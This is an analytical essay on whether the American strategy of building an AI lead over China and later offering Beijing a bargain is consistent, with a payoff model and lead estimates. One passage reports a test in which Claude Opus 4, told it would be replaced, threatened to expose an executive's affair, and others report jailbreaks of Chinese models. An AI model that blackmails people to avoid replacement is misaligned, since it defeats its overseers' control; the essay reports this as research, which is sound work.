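# Racing China on AI now and expecting its agreement later: is the strategy consistent?

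## What is the plan to lead first and bargain with China afterwards?

Some American strategies for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have two stages. The United States and its allies first build a commanding lead over China, then offer China a share of the benefits if it stops competing at the frontier. Critics see a tension because supporters often defend the race by arguing that Beijing does not care about AI catastrophe, yet the later offer seems to depend on Beijing being willing to accept limits.

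Frontier development means building AI systems at least as capable as any that exist. Superintelligence, which the strategies anticipate, is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass harm, through misuse or because people lose control of it. *Chips for Peace* (2024), by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, gives an example of each cause: a model that helps malicious people turn pathogens into weapons, and an AI agent that runs complex business or government operations and that nobody can reliably stop from doing harm.

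The lead is how far American AI is ahead of Chinese AI, usually measured in months or years. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, estimated in May that the lead was several months or more, but warned that such estimates are uncertain. Washington protects the lead mainly through export controls, government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools abroad. Anthropic cites an analysis estimating that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Chinese models are much closer to American ones than you would expect from those figures. Anthropic attributes this to the talent of Chinese researchers, but also to smuggled chips, rented time in data centers outside China, and "distillation", in which a lab trains its own model on answers collected from another lab's model.

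Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) makes the fullest argument that a lead of months or years could matter so much in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay he published after leaving OpenAI. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and make a decade's progress in a year. If he is right, a country slightly behind at the start could soon face weapons decades ahead of its own. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years more advanced lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. A lead also gives a country time for safety. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months to make sure that it still controlled its systems, but Aschenbrenner thinks that with only two months it would almost certainly race on.

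### The offer in the texts of 2024

The best-known wording of the strategy comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about what AI could do for health and prosperity, but a few paragraphs describe an "entente strategy", his "current guess" about how democracies could have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives. He took the name from a then-forthcoming paper by RAND, an American policy research institute. Max Tegmark, a physicist who opposes the strategy, wrote that it was gaining support among people who work on national security, AI safety and technology.

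Under this plan, a coalition of democracies secures the AI supply chain, scales up quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. That should give it a clear advantage, and Amodei says even a temporary one would be enough. The coalition then uses its AI to achieve military superiority (the stick) and offers a share in the benefits of AI (the carrot) to a widening group of countries that support its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei likens this offer to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 initiative on peaceful nuclear technology. As more countries join, the coalition's worst adversaries become isolated. Eventually they are "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world", which means they give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger opponent.

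Amodei writes nothing more about the offer. He does not name China in the passage, although he mentions it shortly before as part of a new Cold War, and he does not promise to leave an authoritarian government alone once it has accepted. Slightly later, he hopes that democracies will use their superior AI to win an "information war", through channels that autocracies lack the technical means to block. He imagines every citizen carrying a superhuman AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. He calls the result he hopes for an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union dissolved. If the Chinese government took this bargain, it would get medicines and growth and avoid a war, but it would have to expect continued pressure on its rule.

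Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published four months earlier, proposes a different trade. The United States would make the offer once it is clear that it will win decisively. China would know by then that it could not win, and would see negotiating as its only option. The United States would also have a reason to settle, because China, if it were about to lose for good, might make a last military attempt to sabotage the American project. The United States would guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, it would get safety norms and nonproliferation, meaning that no further countries acquire the technology.

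In his discussion of the coalition, Aschenbrenner says he wants an inner circle of close allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, to develop superintelligence together. A broader group of countries, which he says should include non-democracies, would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a commitment that nobody will use superintelligence offensively against them. These countries would drop any superintelligence projects of their own, make safety commitments about the AI they deploy, and accept restrictions on "dual-use" applications, which have both civilian and military value.

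He put it more loosely in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He imagined telling Beijing, "You're going to get your slice of the galaxy," and that China could do what it wanted in the new American-led order. He also mentioned an agreement that would allow China some ratio of computing power, "enforced with opposing AIs or whatever". A ratio is a cap, which is much milder than a ban. If China kept, say, a fifth as many chips as the United States, it could run a great deal of AI and perhaps keep developing it at some distance behind the frontier.

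Aschenbrenner opposes making the offer sooner because of the risk of breakout, which means secretly or suddenly resuming forbidden development to gain a decisive advantage. He told Patel that if a three-month head start is enough to win, two evenly matched countries will both be tempted to break any agreement, and each will fear that the other is about to. He therefore has little hope for a mutual limit, an agreement by both sides to restrict frontier development before either has won. A large lead is supposed to change this, presumably because a country two years behind gains little from a three-month sprint.

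### What would China have to give up?

Both versions offer China AI benefits and some form of security in exchange for giving up frontier development, an arrangement this report calls the later deal. This summary is more definite than the originals, especially Amodei's, because he never says what "give up competing" covers. It might mean that China builds no frontier models and uses American ones instead. China could also keep its AI industry and only refrain from turning the products into weapons. Or it might mean giving up rivalry in general, including the contest over Taiwan and over whose rules other countries follow.

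Amodei's wording, taken literally, fits general rivalry best. He writes of competing "with democracies" and does not limit the competition to AI. He also describes the bargain as the same one everybody else gets, which is offered in return for supporting the promotion of democracy. On that reading, the Chinese Communist Party would be agreeing to support a campaign against its own form of government. He may well not have meant this, since the passage is short, he was only offering a guess, and a more natural demand would be that China stop trying to match the coalition's AI and armed forces. But nothing in the essay settles which demand he meant, and the answer makes a large difference to whether anyone in Beijing could accept the bargain.

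Aschenbrenner is clearer. Under his plan, China gives up superintelligence, keeps its political system and relies on a promise of noninterference. The plan leaves open how strict the restriction on dual-use applications would be, and it could be light or severe. A model that helps design vaccines contains a lot of information about pathogens, and one that finds software flaws to repair them can also find them for an attack. If the restriction covered everything with a military use, it would affect much of the ordinary Chinese economy.

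Both are vague about timing. Amodei says only that adversaries will "eventually" be better off accepting. Aschenbrenner's condition is that the outcome be clear to both Washington and Beijing, but he does not explain how Beijing would find out. He wants American labs to guard their secrets as closely as a military base does, so China would have to judge its position without seeing the systems that had supposedly beaten it. Some evidence would be hard to hide, because he expects the winning side to have built a 100-gigawatt computing cluster, and Patel pointed out to him that data centers are visible from space. An observer could estimate a country's computing power from its buildings, but would learn much less about what the country had done with it.

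Neither man says much about what the benefits would be. O'Keefe lists several possible benefits in *Chips for Peace*, published in the online journal *Lawfare* in July 2024, including subsidized access to frontier models, computing capacity reserved for running them, help adapting them to local needs, and cash. He also warns that a country that received chips or the models themselves could leave the agreement and keep them.

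O'Keefe's plan is a variant of the same idea. Member states would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and keeping chips and dangerous models away from non-members. The safety rules would also bind the United States, and members could keep developing frontier AI as long as they met common standards. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies may join. Aschenbrenner expects China to settle because it is losing, whereas O'Keefe thinks China might have to be included because it could catch up. His coalition depends on its lead in chips, and China is trying to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds, the arrangement will be seriously weaker without it.

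### The offer in 2026

Amodei and Anthropic restated the strategy in three texts in the first half of 2026, but none of them includes the later deal.

The first was *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay Amodei published on 26 January, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called a sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei keeps the first half of the entente strategy, arguing that democracies should deny China chips and chipmaking tools and use the time this gains to build powerful AI more carefully. But he no longer describes a point at which China accepts terms. Instead, he writes that a coalition that achieved predominance would defend itself against autocracies, "contain them" and limit their abuses of AI.

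The essay also argues that if democracies stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries would simply carry on. Amodei writes: "I don't see how we could possibly convince them to stop." Out of context, this seems to rule out any deal, but it is an objection to a mutual limit, and someone could accept it and still hope for a bargain after a decisive lead. His reasons apply more broadly, however. He says that AI has enormous economic and military value, and that there is no meaningful way to enforce an agreement to stop. A lead might help with enforcement, since the stronger side can make threats, but it would not make AI less valuable to China.

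His views on autocracy are even harder to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's bargain. He wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which nobody could do while promising noninterference. He also raises the possibility that autocracy is no longer an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists. He is generally skeptical about international cooperation on AI, with one narrow exception for joint restraint on biological weapons, which he thinks may have some chance because even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks.

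Anthropic's paper of 14 May also presents a lead in AI as a source of bargaining power. It describes two versions of 2028, one in which Chinese labs have nearly caught up and one in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. Anthropic argues that the larger lead would help democracies get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states and give Washington leverage to encourage Beijing to cooperate on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. It also supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and believes they will go best when the United States has a large advantage. It does not say what the favorable terms would be, or what China would get for agreeing to them.

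In the good scenario, China is still building AI. When American labs release a major advance in 2028, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030, but nobody has asked it to stop. Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won, whereas Anthropic expects an ongoing contest. Aschenbrenner's plan needs something very like that finish line, because he would make the offer to China when the result is clear, and if the contest never ends, that may never happen.

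In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* offered a new version of the incentives to cooperate. It proposes a global coalition that starts with democracies and gradually admits countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards. The incentives are as strong as in 2024. Members would share the economic gains from AI and defend one another. A country outside the coalition that was three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join. If it does not, the coalition will be well placed to "contain and outcompete" regimes that remain committed to repression.

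Amodei's June essay makes no separate offer to China, and its discussion of geopolitics names the country only in a remark about export controls. In principle China could apply to join like anyone else. The terms are nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's later deal, in which China gives up its AI program and keeps its political system. Amodei would let members continue frontier development and share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, so if China joined, it would receive what export controls now deny it. But it would have to change the way it governs, because members must reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like the ones he proposes for the United States, including a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home. He adds that each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, which is hard to reconcile with a condition about how governments treat their own citizens.

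So the offer to China has shrunk a good deal since 2024, and the original version is gone. Amodei has not withdrawn it in any of these texts, though he could revise a "current guess" without announcing it. But "win first, then trade benefits for restraint" describes his essay of October 2024 rather than his current position. The puzzle about Beijing's motives applies most directly to that essay and to Aschenbrenner. Amodei's later position relies much less on China's consent, but he writes in a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology* that denying chips can slow China for a few years at most, because after that it will make its own. He does not say what would hold China back then.

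## Does the case for racing assume that China is indifferent to AI risk?

The charge of inconsistency against these plans concerns what they assume about Beijing. It has four steps:

1. China gives AI catastrophe no weight.
2. So it will not agree to limits now.
3. So the United States must race.
4. Once China is behind, it will agree to limits.

The first step is to assume risk indifference, meaning that catastrophic AI risk has no weight in Beijing's decisions. If indifference is why China won't agree today, it is hard to see why losing the race would change its answer, since falling behind in AI does not make a country more afraid of it.

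Nobody seems to have published the exact charge that the case for racing assumes China is indifferent to AI risk now but will accept limits later. It is an inference from the texts, and critics tend to attack one part of it at a time. Brian Tse, who founded the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, disputes the assumption of indifference in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, an op-ed in *Time*. He summarizes the argument he opposes as "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" and calls it cover for "a reckless race to the bottom". The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, writes that most people assume cooperation with Beijing on frontier risks is impossible, and that many see China itself as the safety threat. The expectation that China will accept limits later comes mainly from Aschenbrenner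 and from Amodei's essay of October 2024, so the charge applies only to someone who holds both views.

Stefan Bauschard makes a related objection in *The Race to What?* (2026). He finds a "deeper contradiction" in an essay Amodei published in September 2026, which warns that AI could escape human control. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI that is powerful enough to decide the contest between countries. He is questioning whether racing is wise, regardless of what the Chinese government thinks.

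The steps also do not automatically follow from one another. Indifference to AI risk does not prove that China would refuse a limit, because a country that is behind might welcome one that holds back the leader. A Chinese refusal is a reason to race only if losing to China would be worse than the danger the race adds.

### What "indifferent" can mean

Beijing may not believe in the danger. Business Report's *US and China diverge on how best to manage AI's growing risks*, a summary of a New York Times report, says China has generally viewed AI as a manageable technology whose benefits outweigh its risks. That view may be changing. In November the Communist Party's journal *Qiushi* published a warning that AI could threaten human survival, though it did not call for a slowdown, as jacquesthibs reported in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). A government that saw no danger would see no safety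 benefit in a mutual limit, so it would refuse one now unless the limit brought it something else. The later deal offers AI benefits and security, so disbelief need not block it, and a bad accident might also convince Beijing that the danger is real.

Beijing may instead believe that AI is dangerous and not care. The consequences for an agreement would be about the same as if it didn't believe in the danger, except that an accident would not change its view. Few people seem to believe this, and it is not very plausible. An AI that escaped human control would take power from the Communist Party too, and Amodei himself expects even dictatorships to fear bioterrorism.

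China's leaders more likely do care about AI risk but put power or economic growth first. Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" and that nobody should restrict it "simply because of one concern or another" (Faisal, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, 2026). Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" and says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies (The News International, *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026).

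A government that puts power first would reject a limit now if it thought it could still catch up, or if it expected the limit to hurt it more than its rival. It might well reject the later deal too, since that deal asks it to give up power, depending on whether the American lead had convinced it that this power was out of reach anyway. But such a government still gives AI risk some weight, so it is not indifferent, even though it gives power more. The same is true of Washington. When asked in September whether he would support slowing AI over safety fears, Donald Trump answered, "Whoever wins AI wins," according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026).

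Finally, China's leaders may care about AI risk while its companies do little about it. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and official language, finds that Xi Jinping has emphasized balancing safety and development, but that companies and provincial governments often let economic and strategic goals override safety. Beijing could still sign an agreement now or later, but either agreement would be worth less because someone would still have to make the companies comply.

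If China were indifferent to AI risk, because it either did not believe in the danger or did not mind it, it could still accept the later deal for the benefits. China might refuse the deal if it put power first, but that reason has little to do with indifference.

### Aschenbrenner's objection to an early treaty

Aschenbrenner rules out an early treaty even though he imagines both governments taking the danger seriously. In Situational Awareness he calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that by the time Washington and Beijing are alarmed enough to negotiate, they will also have understood that the first to reach superintelligence could dominate the other for good, because both conclusions come from discovering how powerful the technology is. He thinks the temptation to break out of a treaty would then be too strong for it to last.

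Aschenbrenner argues in a footnote that the nuclear agreements of the 1980s are a poor guide to an AI treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals substantially, but each still had thousands of weapons. If one side had cheated and rushed to build more, the other could still have destroyed it, so cheating would have gained little. Aschenbrenner thinks this stability disappears when countries disarm to very low levels or while technology is changing quickly. In a world without nuclear weapons, a country that secretly built a few could threaten everybody else. He also cites the arms limits after the First World War, including the Washington Naval Treaty, as cases where disarming during rapid change reduced stability. If a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, an AI treaty would have the same weakness. He adds that countries have not done well with climate treaties, which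 he considers a much easier problem.

This argument does not depend on how Beijing feels about catastrophe. Aschenbrenner writes that he does not know the Party's intentions, and allows that it might behave responsibly abroad even with superintelligence. He also considers whether Chinese leaders might decide AI threatens their rule and impose "stifling regulation", though he would not count on it. He comes closest to assuming indifference when he writes that China might reach superintelligence first if it stole an American model that could do AI research and were willing to be less cautious than the United States.

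Aschenbrenner's argument is weakest where it assumes that a frightened government would still regard superintelligence as a prize. That is reasonable if the government fears terrorism or its rival. But if both governments came to think that whoever built superintelligence would probably lose control of it, they would be much less tempted to break the treaty, because the one that broke it would be running that risk itself. Aschenbrenner says little about this case because he counts on the lead to provide time to solve the problem of control.

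### Amodei's view in 2025, and since

Amodei gave a similar explanation in a 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. If the two countries are evenly matched, he said, it will "completely rationally make sense for both sides" to keep going, because AI is so valuable. He made an exception for "very strong evidence of danger", but did not think anybody had such evidence yet. The existing arguments worried him, but he thought they were nowhere near strong enough to make two competing superpowers give up the technology or pause.

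He contrasted this with competition between American companies, which can all accept safety rules because they are bound by the same law, as the United States and China are not. He was "relatively skeptical" about cooperation but thought the two countries should try, and he could imagine treaties or shared goals making things perhaps 10% safer.

Amodei understood that American officials who tried to discuss AI safety with China had found little interest, and he said he hoped this would change. But he had not been in those delegations, and his argument did not depend on what they reported. In his account, neither government was convinced, and he told people who want a pause that their "number one task" was to find evidence that would convince both.

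This view is consistent with the later deal. China could refuse limits in 2025 and accept them a few years later because the evidence had improved. By then it might also be bargaining from a weaker position. Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei wanted a two-year lead to make time for safety work, but he thought no larger lead was possible. Because the lead would not last, he expected the world to need some form of international governance eventually, and he wanted the United States to negotiate it "from a place of strength".

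His position has changed since then, and not always in the same direction. In January 2026 he could not see how anyone would persuade autocracies to stop. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had become convinced that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. The News International quotes him as calling for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would "require cooperation with China", although he wants the United States to slow down only as much as it can without letting China catch up. If he thought Beijing gave no weight to the risk of catastrophe, he would have little reason to ask for its cooperation on these grounds.

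### Advocates who point to Chinese carelessness

Some advocates do point to Chinese carelessness. The clearest case is Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy at the time, who appeared before a House committee in June 2025. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that a new system would soon replace the model and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair. Clark told the committee that powerful AI presents this kind of risk, and that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China."

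He drew the same contrast for misuse. When Anthropic put 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons to an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, the model refused 4, while two Claude models refused 12 and 13. The difference is real, but it is between companies. Clark also says that the safeguards Anthropic did find in Chinese models mainly made them conform to Party doctrine. If so, Chinese companies can restrict their models when the state insists, and Beijing could probably get them to take biological weapons just as seriously if it chose to.

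Clark's written answers to the committee that September come closer to matching the whole charge. In *Questions for the Record* (2025), he writes that the lack of basic safeguards in Chinese models shows "why American leadership in establishing these norms is essential." In his next answer, he argues that export controls preserve America's "bargaining position in establishing international norms". On this view, Chinese carelessness is a reason for America to lead, and its lead should help produce rules that China would presumably have to follow. But Clark did not think Beijing was indifferent. That summer he had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us", a line that China Media Project quotes in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) while urging caution about that belief.

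Anthropic makes the same distinction between belief and practice in its May 2026 paper. It acknowledges that more and more researchers in China worry about safety, but argues that this "has not translated into safety practices on par with labs in the US". Only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic presents these figures in a passage about how a close race pushes companies in both countries to release models too soon. Its first and longer argument for a lead over China is based on the threat of authoritarian rule.

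Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, discusses Chinese safety practice in only one paragraph of his Senate testimony, *Statement for the Record* (2025). He notes that leading Chinese labs do not usually publish tests for misalignment (AI behavior that its developers did not intend) and uses this to argue for voluntary international standards. He mainly argues that the Communist Party wants "run-the-table dominance" rather than coexistence. He expects even a trade of chips for minerals to last only until China can make all the advanced technology itself. If he is right, Beijing would regard any later deal as temporary, which is a worse problem for the strategy than indifference to AI risk.

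Politicians and investors usually assume, without explaining why, that China will keep developing AI. After DeepSeek released R1, the White House AI adviser David Sacks said that Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI, "which hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same." Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes this remark and the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Sacks implies that China might not regulate, which could be true for reasons other than indifference to AI risk, and Andreessen is talking about power. House Speaker Mike Johnson likewise rejected a moratorium in September 2026 because it would cost the United States its competitive edge, as Qi reported in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026).

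In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead in AI, and that this lead was why Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails, according to Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The guardrails were meant to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models, which is much less than a limit on frontier development. Still, Bessent described China as already wanting something from talks on AI safety.

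### Who the charge catches

Many of these people fear a dictatorship with powerful AI, so Beijing's view of the risk hardly matters to them. Aschenbrenner imagines robotic soldiers and police who obey one leader perfectly, which would remove the danger of a coup or an uprising and could make the regime permanent. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, warns in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026) that AI lets governments track and coerce particular individuals, and asks whether Beijing will remove every restraint on that power. Good Chinese safety engineering could make this worse, because a dictator gains most from AI that reliably follows orders. Amodei told ChinaTalk that his view of the whole matter would be "completely different" if China had taken a more liberal path.

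The charge of inconsistency therefore does not apply to Aschenbrenner, whose argument against a treaty assumes that both governments are alarmed. It does not apply to Amodei's 2025 position either, because he expected the same refusal from Washington and thought that evidence could change it. Nor does it apply to Johnson, who rejects a moratorium without promising a later deal. It would apply to Clark's line about managing the risk at home if he had meant that Beijing does not care, but he wrote the opposite that same summer.

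The charge of inconsistency does hold against anyone who refuses to negotiate now because they think China doesn't care about AI safety, but expects China to accept limits later out of concern for safety. None of the advocates above defends both positions, though it is easy to end up holding both by adding Aschenbrenner's ending to the slogan that Tse attacks. Someone who expects China to accept limits in return for the benefits and security guarantees avoids the contradiction, but still has to show that an indifferent government would find the offer good enough.

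## Would an indifferent China have reason to accept the deal?

Whether the offer is good enough depends on what China could get by refusing it. If it carried on competing, it might catch up with the United States and keep everything that the later deal asks it to give up. It might also fail and end up weaker, with no agreement. One inequality can hold both possibilities. China accepts the later deal if

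**qB ≥ pW − (1 − p)C − rL**

The left side is what accepting is worth to Beijing, and the right side is what carrying on is worth.

- B is the worth of what the United States offers, such as medicines, growth and a promise of noninterference.
- q is the chance that the United States keeps its promises.
- W is the worth of catching up.
- p is the chance that China catches up anyway.
- C is the cost that the United States and its allies impose if China tries to catch up and fails.
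- r is the amount by which carrying on raises the chance of an AI catastrophe.
- L is the loss that Beijing would feel if the catastrophe happened.

These are all Beijing's own estimates, which may be wrong. They are measured on the same scale, where zero means China stops developing frontier AI and gets nothing in return. Risk indifference means rL is zero, either because Beijing sees no danger (r = 0) or because it would not mind the result (L = 0).

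Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers in this example are purely illustrative. Suppose that the offer is worth 40, catching up is worth 100 and failing costs 20, and that Beijing gives the United States an even chance of keeping its word. Accepting is then worth 0.5 × 40, or 20. If China has a 40% chance of catching up, carrying on is worth 0.4 × 100 minus 0.6 × 20, or 28, so an indifferent China refuses. Any one of four changes reverses the answer:

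| Change to the example | Accepting | Carrying on | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 28 | Refuses |
| Beijing's concern is worth 10 (rL = 10) | 20 | 18 | Accepts |
| The chance of catching up falls to 0.3 | 20 | 16 | Accepts |
| The chance of kept promises rises to 0.75 | 30 | 28 | Accepts |
| The cost of failing rises to 35 | 20 | 19 | Accepts |

Setting the two sides equal and solving for p shows that China would still settle if its chance of catching up were at most (qB + C + rL) / (W + C). For the indifferent China in the example, this limit is 40/120, or 33%. If China's concern were worth 10, the limit would be 50/120, or 42%.

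An indifferent government can therefore refuse limits today and accept the later deal in a few years without changing its mind about AI risk, as long as its prospects have changed. Assuming that China is indifferent and that it will agree later is consistent. But if concern about AI risk won't persuade China, a larger lead, harsher pressure or better promises will have to. Beijing's supposed indifference would make the race harder to end, which is awkward for people who use it to justify racing.

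Harsher pressure has limits, since China can hit back. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point to China's hold on critical raw materials, magnets and batteries in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study for the research firm Rhodium Group. They write that Beijing "stands ready to retaliate" against tighter controls. Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society who worked for 35 years in the technology business in China, doubts that a lead would give Washington much to threaten with. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he argues that the advantage could disappear within weeks or months unless the United States used it for an all-out attack, which would bring a devastating response. If Beijing is sure that Washington would never attack, C may stay small even when the lead is large.

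Concern might also help less than the table suggests. The later deal would stop only Chinese development, and the American systems would still exist after China signed, so r covers only the danger that China adds by continuing. A government terrified of superintelligence could therefore have a very large L but a very small r. If L were 1,000, a one-point rise in the chance of catastrophe would give the 10 in the table, but a tenth of a point would give only 1. Concern would matter more if Chinese competition were making the American labs hurry, because China could then make the American systems safer by dropping out.

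### What the numbers leave out

Accepting the deal might itself be a loss for a government that cares about its standing. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not agree to slow AI development on terms that leave it permanently in second place. They want Washington to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal instead. The later deal would require more of China than the agreement they think it would reject, because China would have to accept second place as a condition.

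Chinese officials may also fear for the regime. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a May 2026 opinion column in Townhall, the columnist recalls mentioning to a Chinese counterpart in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union had taken to build toward nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is a single remark from an unnamed person, but Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" would have done little to reassure them.

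A loss of this kind is subtracted from the left side of the inequality. If accepting second place means a loss of 20 in the example, that cancels the whole value of the offer, and an indifferent China holds out until its chance of catching up falls to 17%. If the leadership would not accept second place on any terms, a better offer does not help.

Goujon and colleagues criticize American plans that assume governments will "readily trade sovereignty for access to US-controlled technologies". They cite Anthropic's suspension of its Fable 5 model in 2026, days after launch. Someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, and the resulting export-control shutdown cut off every user. They say the episode provoked a backlash from industry and middle powers. A government that had given up its own frontier labs would be much more exposed to such a shutdown.

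Beijing has already turned down some American technology. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China for a 25% fee. Beijing then required Chinese companies to get approval before buying any, and according to Graylin, remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that Nvidia had sold none. Chinese labs were short of chips at the time, so Beijing was apparently willing to slow them down for the sake of self-reliance. It may also have thought that Chinese chips would soon be good enough, in which case the refusal is better evidence of a high p than of pride.

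The example also treats a broken promise as worth zero, but China could be much worse off than that if it dismantled its frontier program and then lost the protection it had been promised. If a broken promise is worth −20, accepting is worth only 10, and the break-even chance falls from 33% to 25%.

China's leadership also includes groups that may judge the deal differently. If several of them can each block it, the offer has to satisfy the least willing. In the example, an economic official who put the chance of catching up at 30% would accept, and a general who put it at 40% would refuse. Outsiders can learn little about what these groups believe from their public statements. Anthropic notes that executives at top Chinese labs worry that a lack of chips will put them further behind, while the Chinese sources calling export controls futile are mainly officials and state media, who are probably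 trying to influence Washington. The executives have an interest too, since they want to buy the chips.

Even China's leaders may not know how well their own companies are doing. Graylin describes Chinese AI as a fiercely competitive industry and says neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. He adds that the state can still direct companies when it thinks critical national interests are at stake. So Beijing could probably enforce a decision to stop, but it might base that decision on a poor estimate of p, and an unexpected success at one lab could suddenly change the estimate.

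A more dangerous omission is that China has a third option, which could be sabotage. Bauschard also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and a footnote in Situational Awareness explains why Aschenbrenner fears sabotage. He expects a limited period before the leading country's advantage becomes permanent, during which its rivals will have "a big incentive" to disable its computing clusters. He also thinks superintelligence could let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear forces. A government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent within a year or two might take risks it would otherwise never take.

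If a strike on American data centers had an even chance of working, and Beijing would gain 80 if it succeeded and lose 30 if it failed, the strike would be worth 0.5 × 80 minus 0.5 × 30, or 25, which beats the deal's 20. If Beijing would lose 50 from a failed strike, the strike would be worth 15 and China would prefer the deal. Neither calculation depends on China's chance of catching up. A growing American lead therefore makes carrying on less attractive but does not by itself make a strike less attractive, so at some point Beijing is choosing between settling and attacking. Better American defenses would make a strike less tempting. So would an offer made before Beijing was desperate, but Aschenbrenner wants to wait until China knows it cannot win.

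Some scholars reject the idea of a single prize. In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026), philosophers at the University of Hong Kong, compare AI to a stag hunt, a game in which each hunter can catch a rabbit alone but needs the others to catch a stag. They point out that one country's use of an AI model doesn't leave less of it for another, and that anyone can run DeepSeek's models for free. Graylin agrees that the stag hunt fits the commercial side of AI, but he thinks security is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is tempted to compete whatever the other does. That seems right, because two countries can share a cure for a disease but can't both have military dominance.

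If much of the value of AI can be shared, the American offer is worth less. Graylin reports that recent Chinese models came within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. China could get much of the promised growth from models like these without accepting the deal. But China would also gain less by catching up, so the net effect on whether it would accept is unclear. It would help if American strategists said which benefits China could not produce for itself.

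### How far ahead is the United States?

The lead, which affects Beijing's estimate of p, is the easiest of these quantities to check. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026) proposes extending it to "buy more time to manage risks and increase US leverage". Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 of a "healthy lead, say 2 years". No estimate from 2026 comes close to that, but the estimates differ so much that they seem to measure different things.

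Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from about two to eight months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines many benchmarks into one index. Chinese models have trailed American ones on that index by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has stayed between four and 14 months. Graylin puts the gap at two to three months, down from 12 to 14.

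Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. This is only indirect evidence about China, since other countries release open-weight models too. But in July CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, though still behind the American frontier.

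The gap between the top American and Chinese models looks almost trivial when it is estimated in percent. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%, Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported a gap of about 3%, which is no lower than Stanford's figure.

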